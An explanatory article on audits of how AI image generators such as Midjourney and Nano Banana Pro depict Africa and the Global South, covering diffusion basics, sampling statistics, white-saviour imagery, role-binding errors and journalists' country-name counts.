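# Audits of how AI image generators depict Africa and the Global South: white saviours, poverty and national stereotypes

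## Image generators, audits and the pictures of Africa they are tested for

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL-E are well-known examples. Since 2022 researchers and journalists have tested such systems by asking for pictures of African countries, poorer countries elsewhere and the people who live there. The results they recorded include white helpers among Black children, huts, worn clothing and a single costume used to represent a whole nation. In this kind of test, called an audit, the auditor feeds chosen prompts to a system and looks for patterns in the output, usually without access to the system's internals. Aid and health organisations had been publishing photographs much like these images for decades before the technology existed.

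### From caption to picture

Training starts from a very large collection of pictures with captions. A program takes one picture, adds random noise to it (something like the grain on an untuned television) and gives a neural network the spoiled picture, the caption and a number for the amount of noise. The network has to guess the noise. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the mathematics: the network ε_θ(x_t, t, c) takes the noisy image x_t, the step t and the encoded caption c, and training reduces the average squared difference between its guess and the noise ε that the program really added:

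loss = average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The caption helps the network guess, so over many millions of examples the network learns which shapes and colours go with which words. It learns to associate the word "Africa" with whatever is common to pictures that have "Africa" in their captions.

The same network generates pictures by removing noise. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023), a visual guide to Stable Diffusion for non-experts, breaks the process into steps. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a text encoder turns the tokens into lists of numbers. The image network starts with random noise, then repeatedly predicts the noise and removes some of it, using the encoded prompt as a guide each time. A setting called the guidance scale controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. The network works on a compressed version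 of the picture, an idea from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) that greatly reduced the computing needed. A last step expands the result to full size.

The prompt "a house in Nigeria" does not mention the roof, the road, the decade or the owner's income, but the picture has to show a roof and usually hints at the rest. A model's default is what it draws for a feature the prompt leaves open, and audits of how generators depict Africa largely test these defaults. One word can change many defaults at once. When Lee and colleagues added "pixar" to a prompt for a bunny, the animal became more cartoonish and its colours more vivid, while its pose stayed the same. Naming a country may change the picture of a house in much the same way.

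Image generators have changed since the first audits. Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, ran more than 300 controlled experiments at Princeton on how to build one. Early systems mostly read the prompt with CLIP, an encoder that links text to images; recent ones often use a large language model instead. Training captions have changed too, and Zeng and colleagues had another model write a long description of each of 168 million images. Training on long captions produced stronger generators that did worse on short prompts, but rewriting the prompt before generation fixed this. If an auditor types "a house in Nigeria" into a service that rewrites prompts, the image is based on the longer text, and the auditor may not be able to tell whether the rewriter or the generator added a detail such as a tin roof. Zeng and colleagues add that the makers of many leading models release the model but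 not its training data, so an outsider can seldom trace a default to its source.

The picture also depends partly on chance, because a random seed sets the starting noise and each new seed gives a new picture for the same prompt. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) reports a test of 22,512 prompts on two models with 1,024 seeds each, some 46 million pictures. A classifier could identify the seed from the picture alone more than 99.9% of the time. Some seeds tended to produce greyscale pictures or broad white skies, and the seed largely determined the main object's position and size. An auditor studying who appears in the middle of the frame therefore needs many seeds, since a single picture shows only that the model can produce it.

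Reusing a seed does not guarantee the same picture either. In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on three types of graphics processor and found that the output also depended on the processor and on which requests were processed in the same batch. In most cases the altered picture was an equally valid answer to the prompt. The researchers want safety audits to report the serving setup. Rerunning a published audit will probably produce different pictures, though the percentages may be the same.

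### Counting pictures

In a basic audit, the auditor chooses prompts, generates many pictures for each, labels every picture and compares how often each label appears. Labels might cover skin tone, type of dwelling, clothing, or who is helping whom. Either people or another model can do the labelling, and both make mistakes. Some labels are also harder to judge than others; "thatched roof" is much easier than "poor".

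A percentage from an audit is hard to interpret without a comparison. If 70% of the pictures for "a house in Ghana" show thatch, the auditor can compare that figure with results for "a house in Norway", with results for "a house", or with statistics on Ghanaian housing. The first two comparisons show whether naming Ghana changes the pictures, but the auditor needs the housing statistics to judge whether the pictures are wrong.

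The precision of an audit also depends on the number of pictures. Suppose that 50 out of 100 pictures for one prompt show a hut. The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in n independent pictures is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In this case it is 1.96 × √(0.25/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the model's long-run rate for this prompt could plausibly lie between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures, so the margin would be about 5 points with 400 pictures and about 20 with 25.

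The margin of error is wider when comparing two prompts than when measuring one. With 100 pictures for each prompt, the margin on the difference is about 14 percentage points, so a result of 50% for one country and 60% for another is not firm evidence that the model treats them differently. Very small tests can also miss a feature entirely. If a model draws it a quarter of the time, about one in eighteen tests of ten pictures will not show it, so never seeing it in ten tries is weaker evidence than it sounds.

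These calculations cover only sampling error. They do not account for labelling errors or apply to other prompts. Ten thousand pictures for "a house in Nigeria" would estimate that one share to within a percentage point but provide no estimate for "a flat in Lagos". An auditor needs many prompts to describe how a model depicts Nigeria, and many countries as well to describe how it depicts Africa.

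### Names for the pictures

Auditors took most of their categories from critics of charity and health photography. For *Assembling a global health image* (2024), Alenichev, de Laat and colleagues interviewed 29 photographers who had worked for global-health organisations. Arsenii Alenichev had also led the 2023 experiment that asked Midjourney for Black African doctors treating white children. Alenichev and colleagues define a white-saviour image as one that shows international aid workers in a way that emphasises white people as the providers of care, usually in the centre, with Black and brown people, mostly children, around them. Poverty porn stresses individual suffering and nudity for a visceral effect, though critics also use the term for any display of extreme poverty meant to provoke pity or donations. A suffering subject is a person shown only as ill, hungry or poor, without agency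 or context.

The photographers traced the suffering subject and poverty porn to the photojournalism of the 1980s, and the white saviour to the 1990s. These dates come from their memories, and Alenichev and colleagues point out that the saviour scene resembles much earlier colonial pictures. As criticism grew, organisations set up communication teams to produce more sensitive images. Some of the photographers criticised these images as sanitised.

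Several photographers described organisations deciding in advance what a picture should show. A client asked one photographer in southern Africa for a picture of a malnourished child, undressed, on an old-fashioned weighing scale, and the photographer refused. Another went to a refugee camp in East Africa to document malnutrition and found five malnourished babies in the wards, a number the photographer considered normal. The communications team's instructions were to "find the best looking baby" and build a story on it. A West African photographer's client wanted a picture of a kind of baobab that grows in Madagascar, and the photographer replied that the client could use AI or send the photographer there. Alenichev and colleagues contacted more than 100 photographers and interviewed 29, so the interviews show that such requests occur but not how often.

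Some of these terms are easier to turn into labels than others. Labellers can see skin colour, a stethoscope and who is at the centre of the picture. But whether someone appears *only* as poor depends on what the picture leaves out, and two labellers may well disagree. Sarfo and Owusuaa (2026), in *Repositioning Global Health*, define saviourism as a paternalistic relation in which people from richer countries figure as the rescuers of poorer ones. A photograph of a hungry child above a charity's logo can fit that definition without showing a white person, so a count of white faces would miss it.

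"Global South" is a loose label for the countries of Africa, Latin America, much of Asia and Oceania. It does not follow the equator, since it includes India, which lies entirely north of it, and excludes Australia. Critics also object that a single label hides how much these countries differ in wealth and power. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge the category's limits but keep it because, for them, it marks earlier colonial relations and the unequal terms on which these countries entered world markets. Other researchers prefer "low- and middle-income countries", which classifies countries by income and leaves out this history. With either label, readers of an audit have to check which countries were named in the prompts, because results for three countries can't represent the whole group.

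### The photographs that came first

Auditors can also compare generated images with existing photographs, but this can mislead them. If the photographs of African clinics are unrepresentative, a generator could match them perfectly and still misrepresent the clinics.

*The use of imagery in global health* (Charani, Shariq and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet Global Health* in January 2023, examined such photographs. The study grew out of annoyance with a health organisation that had asked some of the researchers for a talk on antibiotic resistance for clinicians in East Africa. The organisation sent their slides back with a picture of Black women in traditional dress holding candles. The women were Nigerians on their way to church. *People of colour* (Charani and Mendelson, 2023) reports that the team wondered whether slides for a European audience would have shown nuns.

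They picked 14 major organisations in infectious disease, most of them based in rich countries, and collected the pictures from 118 public reports of 2015 to 2022. A press release, the University of Cape Town's *Scientists condemn imbalanced and discriminatory use of imagery in global health* (2022), gives the counts:

| What the pictures show | Number | Share of all 1,115 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable people | 859 | 77% |
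| Health professionals | 370 | 33% |
| Other adults | 402 | 36% |
| Children | 393 | 35% |

The lower three rows overlap because one picture can show both a nurse and a child. The researchers judged the pictures of people on relevance to the topic, the integrity of the person shown, evidence of consent, and fairness of representation. They found no standard written for health images, so they worked out their own by consensus, drawing on codes for photographers and aid organisations.

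Two-thirds of the images showed people of colour, as did nine in ten of the images of children. These shares are weak evidence of bias by themselves, because the reports dealt with infectious diseases, which affect poorer countries most, and because most of the world's people are not white. The way people were pictured is stronger evidence. Pictures from the Global South were mostly candid and often taken in clinics, and some showed patients in distress or under examination. Pictures from the Global North tended to be staged in spotless settings, sometimes with actors. Charani and colleagues concluded that the reports gave women and children from low- and middle-income countries less dignity, respect and power than those from rich countries.

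Charani said in an interview for One Health Trust's *Picture This* that the team hardly ever saw evidence of consent, and that children often appeared in vulnerable situations with no parent or guardian. Consent may have been sought but not recorded in the reports, and readers cannot check. The dignity finding rests on the researchers' own judgement. They chose the 14 organisations deliberately, so the percentages describe those organisations' reports and cannot be generalised to photographs of Africa.

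In response to the study, editors of the Lancet journals promised new image guidelines. In *The Use and Creation of Photographic Imagery in Global Health*, Harrison, Kalbarczyk and Nonyane (2025) based their advice to universities on the study's four criteria and repeated the complaint that such pictures end up "generating pity rather than empathy".

*Equitable imagery in global health* (Cardoso Pinto, Koch and colleagues, 2026) examines how practitioners now see the problem. It draws on interviews with 19 people who commission, make or use such imagery, including photographers, academics and health workers, and a survey of 18 teenagers on a photography course in Khayelitsha, a township of Cape Town. Much of the discussion in the interviews was about who decides what to photograph. Interviewees thought that organisations are drawn to stereotyped pictures because they expect them to raise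 more money, and that local photographers sometimes supply them because they assume a Western audience will buy them. They did not think a signed form was enough for consent. They wanted a conversation that also covers later uses, and they doubted that someone in a crisis can freely refuse to be photographed. They disagreed about rules. Strict guidelines can set a minimum standard, but some feared that photographers would then deliver pictures that meet the guidelines instead of showing what is there.

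The group was small and self-selected, and it included no funders. The researchers found some participants among people who had already shown interest in the 2023 criteria, and Charani is an author of both studies, so the favourable opinion of those criteria carries less weight. The remarks on AI come from the researchers' own discussion, which cites earlier work, not from the interviews. They write that generated pictures might protect the privacy of real patients but could also repeat the sensational poverty and the saviours in training data. The old criteria fit generated pictures worst on consent, because a generated child has no guardian to ask, although the children in the training photographs had guardians.

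## Prompts about doctors, volunteers and children in Africa

In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist at Oxford, tried to get Midjourney to reverse the roles in the familiar aid photograph and show a Black African doctor caring for white children. He worked with Patricia Kingori, an Oxford sociologist and his adviser, and Koen Peeters Grietens, an anthropologist at the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp. They published the results that August in *Reflections before the storm*, a comment in *The Lancet Global Health*. Only one of several hundred pictures showed a Black adult tending a white child. Midjourney may have reproduced a stereotype from its training pictures, or it may have been bad at matching descriptions to the right people, whatever the subject. Other evidence on doctors, volunteers and patients helps to distinguish between these explanations.

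### The photograph with the roles exchanged

Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs*, a 2023 report by the science writer Carmen Drahl for the American broadcaster NPR, gives the fullest account of the prompts and counts. Alenichev wanted to invert the stereotypes of the white saviour and the suffering Black child, so he typed prompts such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". Another prompt described a traditional African healer helping poor and sick white children. The team chose Midjourney because they had read that it was good at making photo-like images, and they used only version 5.1, released in May 2023.

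Midjourney could generate Black African doctors and white suffering children in separate images, but it failed when one prompt asked for both. Alenichev and Peeters Grietens then made the prompts more specific by having the doctors give the children food, vaccines or medicine. They also requested other health scenes, including "HIV patient receiving care", which specifies neither skin colour nor place.

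| Request | Pictures | Count | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black African doctors with white children | over 350 | 22 with white doctors | about 6% | 4–9% |
| HIV patients | 150 | 148 Black patients | 99% | 95–99.6% |
| Traditional African healers with white children | 152 | 25 with white men in beads and bold prints | 16% | 11–23% |
| The same healer requests | 152 | 1 Black healer with a white child | 0.7% | 0.1–4% |

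The intervals use Wilson's method, which works better than the simple margin-of-error formula when a share is close to 0 or 100%. They are probably too narrow, because the method assumes the pictures are independent draws from one process, but the researchers kept changing the wording of the prompts.

Accounts differ on whether the children were always Black. A caption in the NPR report describes them as "always" Black, while the article says "almost always". *Perpetuating Prejudice*, a press release from the Institute of Tropical Medicine, says the patients had dark skin every time in over 300 attempts. The one exception is a picture of a Black African healer holding the hands of a shirtless white child who wears several bead necklaces, an outfit Alenichev called a caricature of African dress. That picture came from a request for healers, so "always" may be accurate for the prompts about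 doctors.

The children's race was wrong more often than the doctor's. In one clear case described by the University of Oxford's Ethox Centre, the prompt "Black African doctor is helping poor and sick White children, photojournalism" produced a white doctor helping Black children. But white doctors appeared in only about one picture in sixteen. In most of the others, the doctor was presumably Black, as requested, but the children were Black instead of white. Those pictures didn't match the prompt, but a Black doctor treating Black patients is an ordinary scene in an African clinic and not a white-saviour image.

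Alenichev did not present this as a rigorous study. The figure of 22 is his estimate, and the published accounts do not break the counts down by prompt or explain who labelled the pictures. Because the researchers revised their prompts as they went, the percentages do not give the failure rate for any particular prompt. But they tried many wordings, which makes the near-total failure harder to attribute to the wording of one prompt. The conclusions in the press releases are broader than the test. The Antwerp release describes "AI" as reinforcing racial stereotypes, but the researchers tested only one version of one product.

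The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. "Poor", "sick" and "suffering" are typical of appeals for aid, and "photojournalism" names the genre to which photographers have traced the suffering subject. Alenichev and his co-authors named that genre while asking for a scene that breaks its conventions. A prompt for a Black doctor giving a white child a routine check-up would have been a fairer test of whether Midjourney could draw that pairing at all.

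### Losing track of who is who

Attribute binding means attaching each described feature to the right person or object when a prompt names several. It is difficult for image generators for a reason unrelated to race. The encoded prompt guides the whole picture at once, and no component contains a rule assigning "white" to the children and "Black" to the doctor. The network has to learn the pairing from examples, and it can produce a picture that includes the requested features but attaches them to the wrong people or objects.

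Tests on neutral subjects show the same weakness in models of that period. *TIAM* (2024) measured how well several diffusion models followed prompts about coloured objects. Most could colour one object correctly, but they did worse as the prompt named more objects. A model with this weakness would succeed with each half of the prompt and fail with the combination, as Midjourney did.

The healer pictures fit even better with the idea that the generator applied the children's skin colour to the adults. If the healer prompt quoted by NPR is typical, the only skin colour in those prompts was "white", and it described the children. Yet 16% of the pictures showed white men dressed as African healers. Traditional healers are not usually pictured as white men, so this mix-up is the most likely explanation. The doctor prompts did specify "Black", and white adults appeared in only 6% of those pictures,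 a difference too large to be explained by sampling error. A stereotype of white rescuers would produce more white doctors than white healers.

Weak binding does not explain the direction of the errors. If Midjourney had drawn one Black party and one white party and assigned the colours at random, the requested picture and its reverse would have been equally common. Instead, 22 of the doctor pictures showed white doctors, all of them the reverse of the request if the children were all Black, and none of the doctor pictures was correct. A fair coin comes up tails 22 times in a row about once in four million attempts. The pictures were not fully independent, so the exact odds mean little, but the imbalance is too large for chance. No account mentions pictures in which doctor and children were both white, although pictures in which both were Black were plentiful.

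Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found lopsided errors with harmless subjects too. They compared common scenes, such as a cat chasing a mouse, with their reversals. They used ten actions, including feeding, carrying and holding, and generated 800 pictures with each unmodified model, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL. When the prompt was "mouse chasing cat", the models tended to produce a cat chasing a mouse. They could depict "mouse chasing boy", which must also be rare in photographs. The researchers infer that the models struggle because pictures of the same two participants in the opposite roles are very common, not just because the requested scene is rare.

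This pattern would fit the doctor images well. If pictures of white doctors with Black African children are common and pictures of Black African doctors with white children are rare, a prompt for the rare kind would tend to produce the common kind. The binding and stereotype explanations would then overlap, because weak binding allows the error and existing photographs determine its direction.

The evidence for that mechanism is mixed. *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) measured how often each order of subject, action and object occurred in training data. For scenes in their usual order, such as a dog chasing a ball, pictures followed the prompt better when that order was common (an effect of +0.25) and worse when the reverse was common (−0.40). The researchers expected stronger effects for reversed scenes, such as a ball chasing a dog, because the training data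 mostly showed the usual order, but the effects were weaker.

*Evaluating Semantic Variation in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024) gives some support to each side. DALL-E 3 drew "a dog chasing a cat" correctly in 21 of 30 pictures but did far worse with "a cat chasing a dog", although both are plausible. Some of the failures reversed the roles and others showed no chase at all. Stable Diffusion XL often left out one of the animals. This happened in 12 pictures for "a mouse chasing a cat" and 14 for "a cat chasing a mouse", so familiarity does not explain the omissions. It reversed the roles in only 2 pictures for the first prompt and none for the second.

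The Black children could also have a simpler explanation. The word "African" may lead the model to set the scene in Africa, where most children are Black, and to fill the clinic accordingly. The model would still be overriding an explicit instruction, but it would not need to have learned an association between white people and rescue. This would explain the large majority of the doctor pictures, but not the 22 white doctors, whom the prompt had called both Black and African.

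For the prompt "HIV patient receiving care", the model defaulted to a Black patient in 148 of 150 pictures. Binding errors can't explain this result, because the prompt describes only one person and gives no skin colour to misplace. Roughly two-thirds of people with HIV live in sub-Saharan Africa, so an accurate set would also contain many Black patients, though not 99%. This count is the experiment's clearest evidence of a learned association.

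A model that avoids a stereotype when it depicts one person may still show it when it depicts two. *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant* (Wan and Chang, 2024) tested DALL-E 3 with prompts for one worker and then for two, pairing a job stereotyped as male with one stereotyped as female. Its score is +100 if every figure matches the stereotype and −100 if none does. For the "male" jobs, the score was −30 with one person in the picture (35% of the figures looked male) and almost +50 in pairs (75%). The prompts never specified anyone's gender, so the result can't be explained by the model giving a requested gender to the wrong person.

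Wan and Chang found that DALL-E 3 could draw a woman as chief executive but tended to draw a man when the picture also included an assistant. This weakens the inference that, because Midjourney could draw a Black doctor, the combined prompt must have failed for technical reasons. However, Wan and Chang studied gender, used a different model, and made only three single-person pictures for each job.

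A few control prompts would do much to distinguish between the explanations. The accounts of the 2023 experiment mention only one kind of control, which was to use each half of the prompt on its own.

| Control prompt | What it changes | If the model now gets it right |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor in a green coat treating children in yellow shirts | Neutral colours replace skin colours | General weakness at binding is not enough to explain the failure |
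| A white doctor treating Black African children | Same words, usual roles | The direction matters |
| A Black doctor treating white children in a Norwegian hospital | The place | "African" was determining the children's skin colour |
| A Black African violinist playing to white children | No illness and no rescue | The failure is specific to care |
| A Black African doctor treating East Asian children | One participant, as in "mouse chasing boy" | The familiar picture of white doctors and Black children was interfering |

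The green coat also addresses an ambiguity in the original prompts. Doctors' coats are usually white, so the model could apply "white" to the coat instead of the children. "Pale-skinned" or "blond" would have removed this ambiguity. The original prompts almost always failed, so the controls would not need many pictures. If a control succeeded in 10 of 20 pictures and the original in none of 20, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

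### Binding in current models

Models have improved at this since Midjourney 5.1, although the size of the improvement depends on the test and on whether a person or a model does the marking. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) tested four commercial systems on the 48 hardest prompts from a collection of about 7,000 photograph descriptions. One language model wrote a marking scheme for each picture and another applied it. Google's Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3, while Ideogram 3.0 and Hunyuan 3.0 scored in the mid-60s.

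The marking scheme had a separate code for an attribute on the wrong object, and this was not among the most frequent faults of any of the four systems. Nano Banana Pro lost points mainly for garbled lettering, malformed shapes and wrong counts. Attributes were still sometimes misplaced, as when a prompt described three buildings, each with its own wall colour and balcony, and Hunyuan gave one building the wrong walls. Abdoli and colleagues, who work for the data company Perle, made one picture per prompt and system, had no human check the marks, and used a marking model from the same Google family as the winner. Few of their prompts can have involved anything like a reversed social role, since the descriptions came from real photographs.

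Another set of scores is less flattering. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) lists published results for prompts with several attributes and prompts with several relations:

| Model | Several attributes | Several relations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| Nano Banana (the original, not Pro) | 77.9 | 72.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 79.6 | 65.6 |
| Qwen-Image, marked again for the study | 91.0 | 80.0 |

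The last two rows are for the same model, but its scores for several relations were more than 14 points higher when the researchers ran their own evaluation. A difference of a few points between models therefore means little.

Automatic marking can also be wrong about individual pictures. *EPIC* (2026) re-examined 227 pictures that GenEval, a common test whose tasks include giving two objects different colours, had marked as failures. A newer language model judged that 190 of them, or 84%, met the prompt. *EPIC* also describes GenEval as largely saturated, meaning that good models now score too close to the top to be told apart. A recent model's low GenEval score may reflect marking errors more than faults in its pictures.

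Even the best image models still do poorly on very demanding prompts. *GenOlympiad* (2026) collects prompts at the limit of what these models can do, including counterfactual ones, which describe things that contradict how the world normally looks. Nano Banana Pro had the highest overall score among closed commercial models and was the strongest of them on counterfactual prompts, but it scored only 23.9 out of 100 overall under strict marking and 40.0 under relaxed marking. Nano Banana 2 scored 12.4 and 25.4, so a higher version number does not guarantee that a model follows prompts better.

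GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts first, but another rewriting program made almost no difference. A rewriter could turn "Black African doctor helping white children" into separate descriptions of each person, which would make the prompt easier for the image model to follow.

A leading 2026 model would probably succeed much more often than Midjourney 5.1 did at drawing a Black doctor with white children, which is far easier than most of what *GenOlympiad* contains. Nobody appears to have rerun the 2023 prompts on a 2026 model and published the counts. Even a perfect result would not show what such a model draws when the prompt does not specify who the doctor is.

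### When the prompt leaves the helper open

The Oxford and Antwerp researchers also used a plainer prompt, "doctors help children in Africa". Some of the results showed giraffes and elephants beside Black doctors. *The elephant in the room*, a commentary in *BMJ Global Health* by Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024), reproduces one Midjourney result that shows an elephant as the doctor, supervising children. Another picture from the same prompt is a conventional white-saviour scene.

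The prompt didn't mention an elephant. The model added one because of the word "Africa", or because of "Africa" together with "children", and then put it in the doctor's role. That second step looks like a binding error, with "doctor" attached to the wrong creature. Results from prompts like this one are easier to interpret than those from the inverted prompts because there is no instruction about skin colour or wildlife for the model to mishandle, so they show what it adds by default.

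Alenichev and colleagues argue that such a picture is a predictable product of existing images rather than just a glitch. For decades, scholars have described how Western images show Africa as a place of misery or danger, or as an immense savannah where people and animals live in harmony. The commentary cites a study of 50 films, made over a century, that mostly showed Africa as wild land without cities, an exotic colonial town, or a city of poverty and violence. Tourism also spreads these stereotypes. In 2014 Delta Air Lines used a giraffe to represent Ghana, which has no giraffes. The researchers also tried to find such stereotypes online as fast as possible. In under a minute they found a volunteering website that advertised village visits in Kenya and elephants as part of the "real Ghana experience".

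This makes the origin of the elephant plausible but does not prove it. Alenichev and colleagues acknowledge that the makers of generators keep their training data secret. The researchers also chose the two pictures and give no count, so a reader cannot tell whether the elephant doctor was one result in five or one in five hundred.

In their commentary, Alenichev and colleagues are sceptical of repairs, arguing that better datasets and filters would offer a comforting short-term solution and hide the real photographs and the history behind them. They would rather see money go to local photojournalism, and they hope for a time when health care no longer depends on such pictures. The Ugandan entrepreneur Teddy Ruge, interviewed for the NPR report on Michigan Public, has more faith in the data and wants Africans to overwhelm the databases with their own pictures. The filmmaker Malik Afegbua did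 something similar on a small scale by giving Midjourney reference photographs of elegant older Africans. The disagreement is partly about aims, since a repaired model would help a charity worker who needs an acceptable picture this afternoon, even if the repair did nothing about the existing photographs. That need already existed, as the World Health Organization had used Midjourney for an anti-tobacco campaign in 2023.

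In December 2025, more than two years after the Midjourney experiment, the Guardian got similar results from Nano Banana Pro, a much stronger model. The newspaper entered the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" tens of times, and all but two of the pictures showed a white woman surrounded by Black children, often with grass-roofed huts behind them. Some of the women wore T-shirts with the logo of World Vision, a Christian aid charity, and one wore the name of the Peace Corps, the American government's volunteer programme. The prompt "heroic volunteer saves African children" produced pictures of men in vests with the Red Cross emblem. Alenichev had noticed the same tendency and gave the newspaper his own examples, in which the shirts carried the names of Save the Children and Doctors Without Borders.

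The prompt did not mention logos. World Vision told the Guardian that Google had not contacted it and that it had not given permission to use its logo. Save the Children UK objected to the use of its intellectual property, said the pictures did not represent its work and was considering what action to take. Google replied that some prompts can challenge its tools' guardrails and that it would keep improving its safeguards. That is an odd way to describe an innocent prompt like "volunteer helps children in Africa", since challenging a guardrail usually means trying to get around it.

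The Guardian's count is informal, and the newspaper gives the sample size only as "tens". This matters little for the main finding because the result is so lopsided. If there were only 20 pictures and 2 exceptions, the 95% interval for the share showing the usual scene would still run from about 70% to 97%. Some of the evidence came from Alenichev, so the test is not fully independent of the 2023 group, although the Guardian also generated its own pictures.

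Weak binding is a poor explanation here, because the prompt doesn't specify anyone's colour or sex, and Nano Banana Pro came first in the comparison by Abdoli and colleagues. A model can get better at controlling the features a prompt describes and still use the old defaults for the rest. The logos may even be a result of better lettering, since a model has to be fairly good at it to put a recognisable charity's logo on a T-shirt.

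A stronger objection is that the picture might be accurate. "Volunteer" is a common word in the marketing of trips abroad, and many people who take such trips are white women. But African charities and Red Cross societies also have local volunteers, who almost never appeared in the images. Judging the picture's accuracy would require figures on who volunteers with children in African countries, which the Guardian's test did not include. The test also lacked matching prompts for comparison. "Volunteer helps children" and "volunteer helps children in Norway" would show how much of the scene depends on the word "Africa", and "nurse helps children in Africa" would show how much depends on "volunteer".

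The huts are harder to defend, because a volunteer could just as well help children in a Nairobi classroom. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* promotes the model's reasoning and "world knowledge" and says it can connect to Google Search. Even with these abilities, the model evidently did not vary the setting much. They also make it harder to tell where the huts and logos came from, since the language model that interprets the prompt could have added them.

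The test also covers what was then Google's top image model, but Google's *Nano Banana 2.1* page now lists that version as its best. There seems to be no published count for the prompt "volunteer helps children in Africa" on Nano Banana 2.1 or any other 2026 release, though producing one would take only an afternoon.

### Patients without a country

A much larger study, *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (Wiegand, Jung and colleagues, 2025), found that generators did not show mostly Black and brown people when prompts asked for a patient but named no place. This suggests that they do not simply associate illness with dark skin. The study used the prompt "Photo of the face of a patient with [disease]" for 29 diseases and collected 9,060 pictures from four generators.

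| Source | Share of patients who were white |
|---|---|
| Adobe Firefly | 87% |
| Midjourney | 78% |
| Bing Image Generator | 68% |
| Meta Imagine | 28% |
| Real patients, pooled across diseases | 20% |

This study was much more tightly controlled than the Midjourney experiment. The researchers fixed the wording of the prompts, kept the first result each time unless it was unusable, and used 16 accounts on eight computers. Two people rated each picture independently, and a third settled disagreements. The two raters' agreement on race was high (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). With more than 2,000 pictures per generator, the sampling error on each share is about two percentage points or less. Judging race from a face is still guesswork to some extent, and the raters had to sort people worldwide into categories from the United States census.

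Asian patients were underrepresented too. Wiegand and colleagues give a full breakdown for pyloric stenosis, a blockage of the stomach outlet in babies. Asian patients had the largest shortfall, making up 8% of Adobe's pictures and 39% of real cases. Black patients were close to their true share, at 8% of pictures and 10% of cases, while White patients made up 79% of pictures and 36% of cases.

Fifteen of the diseases carry a social stigma, including HIV, tuberculosis and schizophrenia. Wiegand and colleagues found no substantial over-representation of people of colour among the patients shown with these diseases. Three of the generators, including Midjourney, also showed white patients as sad, anxious or in pain more often than other patients. In aid photography, by contrast, the person shown suffering is usually Black or brown. The researchers say the result could reflect greater empathy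 towards white patients, but they advise caution about this interpretation.

This is consistent with the earlier results. An unspecified patient was usually white in three of the four generators, while children being helped by a doctor or volunteer in Africa were almost always Black. Both patterns would plausibly arise if the training pictures of ordinary medicine came mostly from rich, largely white countries and those of African health care came mostly from aid organisations. The place in the prompt, or a disease strongly linked with a place, would then determine which group of pictures the model draws on.

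The two studies can be compared most directly on HIV. Midjourney 5.1 drew Black patients in 148 of 150 pictures for "HIV patient receiving care". In 2024, 78% of Midjourney's patients were white across all the diseases, including HIV. Both the version and the wording of the prompt had changed. "Receiving care" implies a clinic and a carer, as in an aid photograph, whereas "photo of the face" suggests a portrait. Running both prompts on the same version would show which change mattered.

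Meta's generator came within 8 points of the real share while Adobe's missed by 67, and Wiegand and colleagues suspect that Meta corrected more firmly for bias. They suggest that the same kind of correction may explain why some generators, including Meta's, drew men with premenstrual syndrome and women with prostate cancer. The rules for DALL-E, Gemini and Stable Diffusion at the time did not allow pictures of patients, and Adobe blocked requests for images of HIV and liver cirrhosis. Wiegand and colleagues argue that such refusals may add to the stigma of a disease.

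The pictures date from February and October 2024, so the percentages are for products that have since changed. None of the study's prompts named a country. Comparing pictures from "Photo of the face of a patient with malaria" with pictures from the same prompt ending in "in Ghana" or "in Germany" would show how much a place name alone changes the patient, and would link this study to the ones about Africa.

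## Journalists' counts of pictures made from country names

A prompt such as "a house in Nigeria" names a country and leaves nearly everything else to the model's defaults. In October 2023 Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, published an analysis of 3,000 Midjourney pictures made from such prompts. The Washington Post published an analysis of Stable Diffusion XL about three weeks later. Both found stereotyped people or houses for several countries, including the United States, but only some of the stereotypes involved poverty.

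A BuzzFeed article had already drawn attention to the problem in July 2023. It showed 195 Midjourney pictures of Barbie, each meant to represent a different country. South Sudan's Barbie carried a gun, Lebanon's stood on rubble, and Thailand's had blonde hair. BuzzFeed added a disclaimer and later removed the article. Because there was only one picture per country, readers could not tell whether the gun was typical of Midjourney's pictures for South Sudan or had appeared by chance. Rest of World's journalists avoided this problem by generating 100 pictures for every prompt.

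### Thirty prompts, a hundred pictures each

The journalists combined five nouns (a person, a woman, a house, a street and a plate of food) with six countries: China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and the United States. They included the United States for comparison, because Midjourney is an American company. They named the capital city instead of the country in the prompts for streets. They wrote all the prompts in English and acknowledged that other languages might have given different results.

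The text of the article gives exact counts for only a few features:

| Prompt | What the pictures showed | Count out of 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Indian person | A man | 99 | 95–99.8% |
| An Indian person | A turban or similar headwear | 92 | 85–96% |
| A Mexican person | A sombrero or similar hat | 99 | 95–99.8% |
| An American person | An American flag | 100 | 96–100% |
| An American person | A woman | 94 | 88–97% |
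| A plate of American food | An American flag | 84 | 76–90% |

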